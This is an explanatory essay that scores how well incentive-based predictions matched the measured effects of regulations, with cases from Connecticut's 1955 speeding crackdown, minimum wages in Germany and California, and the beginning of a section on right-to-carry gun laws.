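# How Well Incentive Arguments Have Predicted the Effects of Regulation

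## What an incentive argument claims and how it can be checked

A familiar prediction is that if a government raises the minimum wage, employers will hire fewer people, and the workers the law is meant to help may end up earning less. This follows from the assumption that buyers take less of something, in this case labour, when its price rises, so the prediction can be made without employment figures.

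An incentive argument predicts what a rule will do from how it changes what people gain or lose by their actions. The rule changes how expensive or risky an action is, or makes it more likely to be punished. The people affected respond, and their responses add up to a net effect, which is the change in the outcome the rule was about, such as jobs, road deaths or flats for rent. The reasoning is usually a priori, meaning that the author does it before, or without, looking at data on the rule.

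Supporters of regulation reason this way too. Just before Christmas 1955, Abraham Ribicoff, the governor of Connecticut, announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their driving licence for thirty days for a first offence, sixty days for a second, and indefinitely for a third. He expected the harsher penalties to slow drivers down and so reduce traffic deaths. The social scientists Campbell and Ross later used the episode in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* to work out how to check whether such a prediction had come true.

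Most incentive arguments run four claims together, and the evidence can bear out one of them while sinking another:

- Existence: people do respond to the rule in the way the argument describes.
- Direction: once every response is in, the outcome moves the way the argument says.
- Size: the outcome moves by roughly the predicted amount.
- Completeness: no response that the argument left out matters much.

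In every case in the following sections, each of these four claims is scored as a hit, a miss or unresolved. An argument with no numerical estimate of its effect gets no credit for size, however large the effect turned out to be.

People who make an incentive argument tend to claim, without noticing, that it covers all of a rule's effects. In 1974 the US federal government told the states to lower their speed limits to 55 miles per hour and enforce them strictly, or lose highway money. According to an article in ACCESS Magazine, highway patrols then moved officers onto the interstates from drunk-driving checkpoints and truck inspections. A study that counts deaths only on the highway where the limit changed will miss whatever happened on the roads those officers had left.

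### How much response a backfire needs

Suppose a safety rule cuts the harm done by each act, such as a car trip, by 40 percent. Total harm is the harm per trip times the number of trips, so it returns to its old level when people make 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many trips. The rule therefore increases total harm only if the number of trips grows by more than about 67 percent.

If the activity then grows by 25 percent, which would be a large response, total harm is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 of what it was. Those who predicted a response were right, and it has undone 15 of the 40 points of benefit, but harm is still down by a quarter. Economists call this offsetting behaviour. Backfire is the extreme case, in which the offset is so large that the rule worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. The stronger the rule, the more growth it takes to cancel the benefit. Growth of about 11 percent cancels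 a 10 percent cut in harm per unit of activity, but activity would have to reach five times its original level to cancel an 80 percent cut.

The same point can be expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each one percent change in another. If trips rise by one percent for every one percent fall in harm per trip, an elasticity of −1, the two changes cancel. Compounded over a 40 percent cut in harm per trip, that response gives the same 67 percent rise in trips. Backfire needs a stronger response, which is hard to reach because danger is seldom the whole cost of an activity. Suppose that, with risk and time valued in money, injury risk makes up a tenth of a trip's cost to the driver, and time and fuel make up the rest. A 40 percent cut in risk then lowers the cost of the trip by only 4 percent, and that saving would have to increase trips by more than 67 percent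 for backfire to occur.

This arithmetic takes the 40 percent as given, but people may act both more often and more dangerously each time. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to car safety rules by driving more dangerously. If people do this, the 40 percent is itself in doubt. Anyone making the argument still has to say how much people will respond, because saying that they will respond is not enough.

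### Merton, Hirschman and the stock objections

In a classic 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why people fail to foresee the effects of what they do. His answers included ignorance, error, and a preoccupation with immediate results that keeps people from considering later ones. He also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are always unwelcome. Another of his causes, that a public prediction can change what happens, makes forecasts harder to check. If legislators hear that a rule will destroy jobs and weaken it before passing it, the measured loss may be small even though the forecast was right about the original bill.

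Economists and conservatives had by then long been predicting perverse results. Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that grew into his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, traced the habit from Edmund Burke on the French Revolution, through the critics of the English Poor Laws, to attacks on the American welfare state in the 1980s. He sorted the objections into three theses. The perversity thesis, or backfire, is that a reform will worsen what it sets out to improve. The futility thesis is that the reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger an earlier, more valuable achievement.

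The three theses do not fit the scorecard equally well. The perversity thesis is that a rule moves its target outcome in the wrong direction, and the futility thesis is that the rule has no effect on it, so both cannot be true of the same rule and outcome. Hirschman noticed this and remarked that different critics generally make the two arguments. The New York Review of Books observed that opponents of gun control in the United States have drawn on both. The jeopardy thesis concerns a different outcome, so it can be true even when the rule achieves its goal.

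In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman argued that perverse effects happen, but much less often than people claim. He allowed that compulsory seat belts might make some drivers less careful, but thought total fatal accidents would hardly go up as a result. Usually, he thought, some of a policy's benefit survives. He also argued that minimum wages need not reduce employment, since higher pay might raise productivity and with it employment. And because governments make policy in small repeated steps, they have a chance to spot a perverse tendency and correct it. These arguments are sensible but a priori. Hirschman was studying rhetoric and did not count how often reforms had backfired, so his claim about frequency needs the same checking as the claims he criticised. The matter was still unsettled in 2022, when *The rhetoric of reaction redux* concluded that evidence sometimes supports the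 three theses he criticised, but that they are often speculation.

Two years after the book, Hirschman also criticized reformers' stock arguments in The American Prospect: that disaster will follow unless we act now, that history is moving their way anyway, and that every good reform strengthens every other, so none has a real drawback. In the same article he described a proposal to take child support straight from absent fathers' wages. Somebody circulated a memorandum of everything such fathers might do to escape, such as taking jobs off the books, moving to another state under a new identity, or pressing the mother to have an abortion. Hirschman thought the list was useful, but he objected that you can learn very little about how common a reaction will be by imagining it.

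This also applies to some arguments about AI. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an online essay, tells very short stories in which rules for AI make catastrophe more likely, and presents them more as illustrations of patterns than as forecasts. Stories like these can show that a response is possible, but not how large it would be.

### Why before and after is not enough

Connecticut recorded 324 road deaths in 1955 and 284 in 1956. Ribicoff announced that the state had saved forty lives, a reduction of 12.3 percent, and said the programme was worthwhile.

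Campbell and Ross doubted that the crackdown had caused the fall. The 1955 toll was the highest of the decade, and the jump from 1954 to 1955 was more than twice as large as the fall that followed. Governors crack down after terrible years, which are partly bad luck, so the next year will probably be nearer the average whatever the governor does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a useless rule look effective.

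Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Rhode Island had no crackdown, yet its death rate fell even more steeply in 1956, which weakens Ribicoff's claim. Over the next three years, however, Rhode Island's rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and its neighbours widened each year. An unusually high death rate in 1955 does not easily explain that widening gap. Campbell and Ross concluded that the decline was real and sustained but that nobody could prove the crackdown had caused it.

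On the scorecard, existence is probably a hit. Speeding arrests in the first half of the year dropped from 4,377 to 2,735, though police may simply have charged some speeders with something else. Direction is unresolved but leans towards a hit. There is no good evidence for the figure of forty lives. Completeness is a clear miss, because drivers and judges found ways around Ribicoff's new penalty. Arrests for driving on a suspended licence rose from almost nothing to between 4 and 6 percent of all suspensions, and courts acquitted a larger share of speeders.

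A before-and-after comparison can just as easily make a lax rule look better than it is. After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, safety advocates forecast a disaster. The Cato Institute's *Speed Doesn't Kill* replied that 33 states had promptly raised their limits, and that the national traffic death rate had then reached a record low in 1997, with 66,000 fewer road injuries than in 1995. But roads had been getting safer for other reasons. A review by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) cites research that compared deaths with the number otherwise expected. For 1996 to 1999, the research found 1,100 extra deaths in states that raised the limit on rural interstates to 70 miles per hour and 780 in states that raised it to 75. The advocates seem to have been right about the direction of the effect, and Cato was right that the predicted million extra injuries had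 not happened.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in places that adopted a rule and subtract the change over the same period in places that did not. If collisions fall by 15 percent in one district and by 12 percent in a similar district without the rule, researchers credit the rule with 3 percentage points. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention*, a study of Belfast, found 15 percent fewer collisions at the site after three years, but no statistically significant difference once comparison areas were included. Average speed, which the limit was supposed to lower first, had changed by less than one mile per hour. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel paths without the rule, and nobody can test that directly.

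Synthetic control tries to make that assumption more believable by building a better comparison. Its best-known application is California's Proposition 99, a tobacco-control programme that voters approved in 1988. *Forecasting Algorithms for Causal Inference with Panel Data* (2022) reports that it raised the state cigarette tax from 10 to 35 cents a pack. The incentive argument is simply that people buy fewer cigarettes when the price rises. According to Mendez's *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, average yearly sales in California fell from 116.0 packs per person in 1970–1988 to 60.4 in 1989–2000. Smoking was also declining across the country, so the drop of 55.6 packs is by itself weak evidence of the programme's effect.

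Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller's *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* therefore compares California with a weighted average of other states. *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) explains the logic. The method uses only data from before 1989 to choose weights that make the average track California's sales closely. It then applies the same weights to later years, and this "synthetic California" provides an estimate of what sales would have been without the programme. By 2000, California was selling about 26 fewer packs per person than the synthetic one.

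The size of the estimated effect depends on the method. *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) reports a synthetic control estimate that averages about 20 packs a year over the whole period, but argues that the problem in the Connecticut case can bias this method too. Plain difference-in-differences gives 27.4 packs, which *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) describes as a likely overestimate. *Bayesian Robustness Values for Modern Causal Panel Estimators via Riesz Representations* (2026) reports 15.6 from a hybrid of the two methods and 11.1 from another variant. All of these estimates show a reduction in sales, but the share of the raw decline attributed to the programme ranges from a fifth to a half. Direction is therefore usually much easier to score than size, and a forecast deserves credit for size if it falls within the range that reasonable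 methods produce.

Researchers still need judgment when they have more data. Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that routine applications that ignore the setting can mislead. For instance, if a rule's effect spills over into the comparison states, as Campbell and Ross suspected of Connecticut's crackdown, the comparison understates that effect.

### Which cases qualify

Each case in the following sections has a prediction recorded on a known date, a rule that took effect, and a later measurement of the outcome. Without the date, it would be easy to credit people with forecasts they made after seeing the results.

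These conditions favour famous disputes, which probably makes incentive arguments look less accurate than they are. Few people wrote papers disputing that cigarette taxes would reduce sales, so the literature contains little about easy, correct predictions of that kind. Hirschman similarly observed that critics of social insurance dwell on the programmes that might tempt people out of work and never mention those that tempt nobody, such as disability payments for blindness, since hardly anyone would blind himself to qualify. Some predictions were never tested because legislators found them persuasive and dropped the rule. The cases below therefore show how incentive arguments have done in disputes over rules that passed. Incentive arguments in general may well have a better record of predicting the direction of a rule's effect.

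## Minimum wages and job losses

For nearly a hundred years, economists have studied how minimum wages affect employment. Until the early 1990s, most agreed that a minimum wage set above the market wage would reduce employment, largely because of an a priori argument about how employers hire. Forecasters have since used that argument to make numerical predictions, and governments have adopted the rules anyway, so the predictions can be compared with the results.

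### The competitive argument and the monopsony argument

The argument for job losses assumes a competitive labour market:

1. Many employers want the same workers. An employer who pays less than the going wage gets nobody, and one who pays it can hire as many people as they like.
2. Employers keep hiring until the next worker would bring in less than the wage.
3. The last person hired therefore brings in about as much as they cost.
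4. A floor above the going wage makes that person, and others like them, cost more than they bring in.
5. The employer dismisses them, stops replacing people who leave, or buys machines. Raising prices does not save the jobs, because customers then buy less and there is less work to do.

Economists who think employers have monopsony power, the power to set wages below what competition would give, reject step 1. Because workers differ in where they live, which shifts they can do and what they know about other jobs, an employer who cuts pay slightly loses only some staff, and one who wants more staff has to pay more.

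Suppose a restaurant can keep ten cooks at $14 an hour, and has to raise everyone's pay by 50 cents for each additional cook. Each cook brings in $19 an hour. An eleventh cook would work for $14.50, but the owner would then have to pay all eleven that much, raising the hourly wage bill from $140 to $159.50. The extra cook would cost $19.50 and bring in $19, so the owner stops at ten. If the government sets a minimum wage of $16, fourteen cooks will work for that, and the owner can no longer lower the wage by hiring fewer. Each cook now costs $16 and brings in $19, so the owner hires all fourteen. Pay and employment both rise, and the owner's hourly profit falls from $50 to $42.

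At a minimum wage of $20, though, every cook loses the owner money. Both arguments therefore predict job losses from a high enough floor, but they differ on where the losses start. The monopsony argument alone does not specify that point, so its defenders can always explain job losses after the fact by saying the floor was too high.

An employer who holds wages down has trouble keeping staff and filling vacancies, so a wage floor should reduce quits. Researchers can check this prediction separately.

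### Germany's forecasts

Germany had minimum wages in some industries but no general one until 1 January 2015, when a minimum of €8.50 an hour took effect. About 4.0 million people, 11.3 percent of employees, had been earning less than that. In the former East Germany, the share was one in five.

German economists almost unanimously opposed the minimum wage. The heads of the big research institutes published a joint appeal against it in March 2008, and in 2014 the government's Council of Economic Experts warned against it, with the trade unions' nominee dissenting. Pusch and Heise (2020), in *The minimum wage in Germany five years on*, cite the best-remembered forecasts. Andreas Knabe, Ronnie Schöb and Marcel Thum estimated that between 425,000 and 910,000 jobs were at risk, and a team at the labour research institute IZA predicted a loss of 570,000.

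In outline, a forecast like this multiplies three numbers: the number of people earning less than the minimum wage, the percentage by which their pay would have to rise, and the own-wage elasticity of employment. The elasticity is the percentage change in a group's employment for each one percent change in its average wage. Surveys can provide the first two numbers. The forecasters could not observe the elasticity for a German minimum wage that did not exist yet, so they had to assume one. Pusch and Heise, drawing on an article by staff of the German Minimum Wage Commission, write that the forecasters assumed a high elasticity and a perfectly competitive market. Thum has since explained that the width of his team's range came from using different models of the labour market.

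The forecasters had some evidence to use. Pooled studies from other countries had mostly found little or no effect on employment. German economists argued that their labour market was different and that the planned floor was higher than those studied abroad. The German floor turned out to be 48 percent of the median wage, compared with 49 percent in Britain, which had had a national minimum since 1999. Most evaluations of Germany's own industry floors had also found few or no job losses. The exceptions were trades where the floor was very high relative to local pay, such as roofing in the east.

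### What happened to German jobs

Germany gained 462,000 jobs in the year to April 2015, but this does not refute the forecast of job losses, since the economy was growing anyway. The minimum wage covered the whole country, so researchers could not compare regions with and without it. Instead, they compared regions, firms and workers that it affected strongly with those that it affected less. This difference-in-differences approach is reasonable, but it misses any effect that fell equally on everyone.

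By 2019 at least nine such studies existed, and all found a fall in mini-jobs, which paid up to €450 a month free of income tax and employee social contributions. There were 153,000 fewer mini-jobs in April 2015 than a year earlier. About half of the people who left them moved into regular jobs, and the rest left the labour market or registered as unemployed. Estimates of the effect on regular jobs were variously positive, negative and zero. Most studies found a slight fall in total employment. Where regular employment suffered, the loss came from slower growth rather than cuts to existing jobs. Pusch and Heise calculated a loss of about 27,000 jobs using a model that includes the extra spending of low-paid workers.

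The headcount also doesn't measure movement between employers. *Just After Minimum Wage Hikes* (2025) cites work on Germany by Dustmann and colleagues, who found that small, inefficient firms closed and their workers found jobs at more productive ones. The competitive argument treats the closures as losses and leaves out the better jobs that followed. Insolvencies and business closures did not rise notably nationwide, so this probably did not happen on a large scale.

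The evidence on working hours is less favorable to supporters of the minimum wage. Full-time employees who had earned less than €8.50 averaged 39.8 paid hours a week in 2014 and 36.7 in 2015. Part-timers' hours fell by a similar proportion. A fall of nearly 8 percent across 4.0 million people is equivalent to losing the work of about 300,000 of them.

### The forecasters mark their own work

Knabe, Schöb and Thum revisited their forecast five years later. According to the ifo Institute's *Introduction of the Minimum Wage Had Negative Effects on Employment in Germany* (2020), they estimated a loss equivalent to 129,000 to 594,000 jobs, mostly from shorter hours. They said the loss was smaller than they had predicted because employers had evaded the law. By their estimate, workers in 2016 had received only 47 percent of the pay rise the law required. With that much evasion, they said, their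 model would have predicted at most 534,000 lost jobs, which is within the range they estimated.

Evasion was common. Employers' answers to an official survey imply that about 750,000 jobs still paid less than the minimum wage in 2016, and the estimate from a household survey is 1.8 million. Evasion helps explain why the forecast was wrong but does not excuse the error, because the forecasters had predicted the effects of introducing a minimum wage in Germany and left this one out.

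The other weakness is that, in the household survey, contracted hours fell but the hours people said they actually worked hardly changed. If a cleaner's contract goes from 40 hours to 37 and the cleaner still works 40, no work has been lost, and the employer is paying less than the legal rate. Counting those three hours as lost employment, and then citing evasion to explain why so little employment was lost, counts the same conduct twice. Employees may have misreported their hours, so the true fall could lie anywhere between the two measures, but the upper part of the 129,000 to 594,000 range is plausible only if hours worked really fell.

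Either way, many workers gained less than the rise in hourly pay suggests. According to the ifo paper, shorter hours almost completely offset the higher hourly pay in the first year. Wage data show that monthly pay for the affected workers rose by about 4 percent from 2014 to 2016, but researchers could not statistically distinguish this increase from no effect.

Supporters of the minimum wage also predicted that better pay would get working people off welfare, but the number of people claiming benefits on top of a wage fell only marginally faster than before. The argument was sound for single people working full time, because legislators had set the minimum wage high enough for them to live without benefits, but they made up only 3 percent of the 1.1 million working claimants. Most claimants lived in larger households, and the usual problem was too few hours.

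### The American dispute

In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states and reported in 1994 that they found no sign of lost jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher, who had found losses by comparing many states over time, disputed this, and their 2008 survey of the research concluded that the evidence mostly pointed to job losses. Much of the debate since then has been over which places make a fair comparison. Around 2010 Arindrajit Dube and others began comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, because the economies of states that raise their minimum wage may already be following different trends from those of other states.

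In 2019 Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer published what became the most influential study finding small effects. They used an event study to compare states that raised their minimum wage with states that made no change, covering 138 state-level increases between 1979 and 2016 and several years before and after each one. They sorted jobs into one-dollar pay bands and found that the number paying less than the new minimum fell, while the number paying the minimum or just above it rose by almost exactly as much.

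Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reran the 2019 study's analysis with largely the same data and found significant job losses, especially in restaurants. They accept the event-study method but attribute the difference in results to two choices in how the 2019 study applied it.

The 2019 study measured jobs per resident, using the population at the time. If a state loses 2 percent of its jobs and 2 percent of its residents after a minimum wage increase, jobs per resident are unchanged and the study records no loss. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez show that population tends to fall where minimum wages rise, and that job losses appear once they hold population fixed or count jobs directly. Whether this corrects the 2019 result depends on why people leave. If they leave because there is less work, the 2019 study missed job losses that the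 minimum wage caused. If they leave states like California because housing is expensive, and those happen to be the states that raise their minimum wage, then dividing by population rightly removes job losses that the minimum wage did not cause. The correlation between higher minimum wages and falling population is consistent with both explanations.

The 2019 study's other choice was to look only at jobs paying between $4 below the new minimum and $5 above it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find losses outside that range as well. A minimum wage can eliminate better-paid jobs if it causes a whole business to close, and several earlier studies have linked minimum wages to closures. However, losses among people earning far more than the minimum would also appear if the states that raised their minimums were doing worse for unrelated reasons.

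Their paper shows that the finding of no effect depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently, but it is less clear that the paper's own choices are right.

Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* makes a simpler comparison, between the thirty states that have raised their minimum wage since 2013 and the twenty that have stayed at the federal $7.25. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had risen 7.7 percent more in the thirty states, and restaurant jobs 0.3 percent more. Comparing neighbouring counties or building a synthetic control gives similar or smaller pay gains and a change in jobs of about −0.5 percent. Jobs are again measured per resident, so the argument about population applies here too. The margin of error on the 0.3 percent estimate is 3.3 points either way, so the true effect could be a loss of 3 percent.

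Studies of quits give the monopsony argument better support than the job counts do. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, followed fast-food restaurants as the minimum wage rose to $15 an hour over seven years. Pay rose substantially and employment did not fall. Fewer workers left their jobs, and wages at McDonald's restaurants rose faster than prices, as you would expect if the owners had been holding wages down. They found that employment rose in the tight labour market after the pandemic.

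### What an elasticity of −0.13 means

Studies of minimum wages cover different workers and different increases, so their job losses are not directly comparable. Dividing each group's percentage job loss by the percentage change in its average pay puts the results on one scale. Studies are also commonly presented using the rise in the legal minimum instead, which misleadingly shrinks the effect. A 25 percent rise in the minimum might raise a group's average pay by only 5 percent, because most of the group already earned more, and dividing by 25 instead of 5 makes the job loss look smaller relative to the change in pay than it is.

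Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, collected estimates from 88 studies. The median of the 72 published in academic journals was −0.13, which means that a group loses 1.3 percent of its jobs when its average wage rises 10 percent. If 1,000 people earn $15 an hour, 13 of them lose their jobs and 987 earn $16.50. Their combined hourly pay rises from $15,000 to about $16,290, or 8.6 percent, compared with 10 percent if no one lost their job.

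The prediction that the law will backfire, leaving low-paid workers as a group with less money, requires an elasticity beyond −1 on this scale. The median is far from that, but it does not count cuts in hours, and the German case suggests that these can matter more than dismissals.

The same scale helps in judging the German forecasts. Hourly pay for workers below the floor rose by roughly 14 percent between 2014 and 2016. If that was 47 percent of the rise the law required, full compliance would have raised pay by about 30 percent. The forecasts of 425,000 to 910,000 lost jobs, out of 4.0 million, amount to a loss of 11 to 23 percent and so imply an elasticity between about −0.35 and −0.75. This calculation is rough, since the two pay figures may come from different data. An elasticity of −0.13 with full compliance would mean about 156,000 lost jobs. Most of the gap between forecast and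 outcome therefore came from the assumed elasticity rather than from evasion.

The median does not correct for selection in which results are reported, and that selection could bias it in either direction. Journals prefer statistically significant results, so researchers may not submit studies that find nothing. Economists long expected job losses, so this publication bias probably exaggerated them in the older literature. Doucouliagos and Stanley pooled 64 American studies in 2009 and found little or no job loss after correcting for it. Estimates published since 2010 do tend to be closer to zero. But "no effect" is now a respectable and even fashionable finding, so selection could also favor it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez essentially accuse the recent literature of this when they say it reports the specifications that tend not to find harm.

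The estimate also depends on which studies are included. Dube and Zipperer's *Minimum Wage Own-Wage Elasticity Repository* (2025), an online collection that had grown to 97 studies, includes only studies that found a significant rise in pay. This is sensible because the elasticity means little if pay did not change, but it also excludes any minimum wage that employers largely ignored.

### California's $20 fast-food wage

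In September 2023 California passed a law raising the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour for workers at fast-food chains with about 60 or more restaurants nationwide. It took effect on 1 April 2024. The new minimum was about 77 percent of the state's median wage, compared with Germany's 48 percent, so it is a much harder test of the idea that moderate minimum wages are harmless.

In an April 2024 commentary for CalMatters, a Californian news site, the economists Michael Reich and Justin Wiltshire described headlines that predicted mass layoffs and the end of fast food as Californians knew it. They called the theory behind the headlines outdated, and argued that because restaurants hold wages down, a higher minimum wage can raise both pay and employment.

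Three teams have since measured the result:

| Study | Pay | Jobs | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | about +8% | −3.5% | about −0.4 |
| Dube, plain difference-in-differences | about +7.5% | −1.4% | −0.19 |
| Dube, with reweighted comparison states | about +7% | −0.3% | −0.04 |
| Reich and Sosinskiy | +11% | no reduction | about 0 |

Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, compared California with the rest of the country. They used official data from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which counts jobs at nearly all employers, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which also track hiring and departures. In the first version, from July 2025, they estimated a loss of about 18,000 jobs. In the latest revision, they estimate that employment fell 3 percent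 in the QCEW and 1.5 percent in the QWI after one year, and about 3.5 percent in both after two. The pay figure in the table, which is used to calculate the elasticity, comes from their summary of the first version for the Cato Institute.

In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) used the same two datasets but compared California only with the twenty states where the federal minimum of $7.25 still applied. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the estimated elasticity ranged from −0.29 to +0.26.

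Reich and Denis Sosinskiy worked mostly from commercial data. *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they took pay data from Glassdoor job postings and the payment company Square, counted workers from mobile-phone locations, and took prices from the delivery service DoorDash. They found that pay for eligible workers rose 11 percent. Many fast-food workers already earned more than $16, so nobody found a pay rise near the 25 percent increase in the legal minimum.

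### Why the California estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about how to adjust for employment trends before the law, when California's fast-food employment was growing slightly faster than the rest of the country's. Clemens and colleagues adjusted for that trend in their first version, and their estimated loss grew from 2.7 to 3.2 percent. Dube reweighted the comparison states to match California's earlier path, and the estimated loss shrank from 1.4 to 0.3 percent. Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of Dube's paper, reports that Idaho makes up 61 percent of this synthetic California and Utah 22 percent. Idaho may be a poor guide to what would have happened in California over the next two years without the law. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) returned to the dispute in October 2026 with *We Just Created More Than 1,000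 Synthetic Controls*.

Dube attributes part of the gap between the datasets to double counting. The QCEW counts everyone on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so if a cook quits halfway through that period and a new one starts, both count. When fewer people quit, this double counting shrinks and the total falls, even if every restaurant has the same number of staff on every shift. Quits and other departures did fall sharply in California, as the monopsony argument predicts. But Dube's QWI figures stop at the end of 2024, and in the later revision by Clemens and colleagues, both datasets show a loss of 3.5 percent after two years. If the change in double counting explained most of the loss, you would expect the QCEW to keep showing a larger loss than the QWI.

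Clemens and colleagues measured the law's effects from September 2023, when it passed. The Sling's *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?*, an opinion piece, objects that this counts changes from the six months before anyone had to pay more as effects of the law. Chains that know a raise is coming might well open fewer restaurants beforehand, so the early start is defensible, but it also makes it harder to separate the law's effects from those of other events that winter.

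Some early reports of no harm relied on provisional job counts. According to a paper from the Pepperdine School of Public Policy, the first figures showed little change in 2024, but revised figures showed that the sector lost 3.2 percent of its jobs, or more than 23,100, in the year to January 2025. Fast-food employment nationally rose 0.8 percent over the same period. That comparison is too crude to show how many of those losses the law caused, but the revision was about as large as the largest effect in dispute.

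The Shift Project's *Early Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage* (2024) found no effect on hours, the weak spot in the German case. It surveyed 3,420 Californian fast-food workers only months after the increase and compared them with retail workers in the state and with fast-food and retail workers elsewhere in the West. Rogelberg also mentions a University of California, Santa Cruz, study that interviewed restaurant managers and owners and associated the law with shorter hours and fewer benefits.

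The price estimates are further apart than they look. Reich and Sosinskiy found an increase of about 1.5 percent, or six cents on a $4 item. Reich reasons that labour is about 30 percent of a restaurant's costs, so an 11 percent pay rise adds about 3 percent, and owners pass on half of that. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of eating out rose 3.3 to 3.6 percent more in four Californian metropolitan areas than in 17 elsewhere. Fast food and similar restaurants make up only about half of that index. If they had caused the whole increase, their prices would have to have risen by around 7 percent, more than twice the increase Reich's figures imply even if owners passed on the full cost. Clemens and colleagues think that full-service restaurants raised prices as well, partly because they compete for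 the same staff. Something else may have pushed up Californian restaurant prices in 2024, although prices in the state for goods that the law did not affect, such as groceries, showed no unusual rise.

### How much depends on the height of the floor

Economists on both sides expect a high minimum wage to do more damage than a low one. Jonathan Meer, one of Clemens's co-authors, told the San Diego Voice & Viewpoint that relatively small increases are unlikely to have major short-run effects on employment, and that California interested his team because its increase was so large. In Japan, according to *Just After Minimum Wage Hikes*, prefectures where the minimum was higher relative to the median wage had worse employment results after increases. *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities* (Karabarbounis, Lise and Nath, 2022) found substantial losses in restaurants, retail and health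 care after large, permanent increases in Minneapolis and Saint Paul, even after allowing for the pandemic and the civil unrest there. By contrast, among the thirty states Dube studied, the third with the highest minimums show no sign of larger losses.

The evidence does not show exactly how high a minimum wage can go before job losses become serious. Germany lost few jobs with a minimum at 48 percent of the median wage. California, with a minimum at 77 percent of the median, lost somewhere between almost none and 3.5 percent of its fast-food jobs, which is less than a naive reading of the competitive argument would suggest for a minimum that high.

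### Scoring the predictions

For the forecast of job losses:

- Existence is a hit. German employers cut mini-jobs and contracted hours, and restaurants in California raised prices.
- Direction is a narrow hit in Germany, where most studies found slightly lower total employment. In the United States it is unresolved. The two-year California figures lean towards a hit.
- Size is a miss in Germany. The best estimates of lost jobs are far below 425,000, and only the forecasters' broadest count, which treats shorter contracts as lost work, overlaps with their range. The Californian headlines about mass layoffs had no number attached and get no credit. A loss of 3.5 percent would not usually count as mass layoffs anyway.
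- Completeness is a miss. The forecasts left out evasion, lower turnover and moves to better firms.

The monopsony argument was right that the effect exists, since worker departures fell sharply in California and in the earlier move to $15. Its stronger claim, that employment will rise, has mostly failed so far, apart from the post-pandemic result of Wiltshire and colleagues. The weaker claim, that a moderate minimum wage eliminates few jobs, has held up well, although Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez have made it less secure than it looked in 2024. Reich and Wiltshire gave no figure for the rise in employment, so this argument also gets no credit for predicting size. It was incomplete in Germany, where supporters of the minimum wage did not foresee how far contracts for fewer hours would reduce monthly pay.

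## Right-to-carry gun laws and crime

The two sides of the right-to-carry debate disagree even about whether these laws raise or lower crime, whereas both sides of the minimum wage debate accept that a high enough minimum destroys jobs.

In 1980 most American states either banned people from carrying a concealed handgun or let officials decide who could. A right-to-carry law requires officials to issue a permit to anyone who meets set conditions, such as passing a background check and paying a fee. *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?* (VerBruggen 2022), a review for the conservative Manhattan Institute, counts eight states that adopted such laws in the 1980s, 18 in the 1990s and eight in the 2000s. These laws loosen regulation, and their supporters promised that this would reduce violent crime.

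### Two arguments about the same robber

The argument for right-to-carry laws depends on criminals' fear of being shot. Once permits are easy to get, more law-abiding people carry guns. Robbers cannot see concealed guns, so they don't know which victims are armed, and this uncertainty also protects people who never carry. Some robbers would give up, and others would switch to crimes in which they don't meet the victim. Property crime may therefore rise as violent crime falls, a prediction researchers can test separately.

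Opponents also expect more people to carry guns, but they predict that some arguments that would have ended in fistfights will end in shootings. They expect thieves to steal guns that carriers leave in unlocked cars, and criminals to bring guns because their victims might be armed. They also argue that police will lose time to permit applications and may become reluctant to stop people who could be armed.

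Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *More Guns, More Unintended Consequences*, put both arguments into one equation, adapted from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime:

expected gain from a crime = U(Y) − p(j) × U(f_j) − p(s) × U(f_s)

Here Y is the net proceeds of the crime and U is the value or cost the criminal attaches to an outcome. The chances of being jailed and of being shot are p(j) and p(s), and f_j and f_s are the corresponding penalties. A right-to-carry law raises p(s), which deters crime. If the law makes guns easier to steal, it also raises Y, because an armed robber can take on richer targets such as shops. If police solve fewer crimes, p(j) falls.

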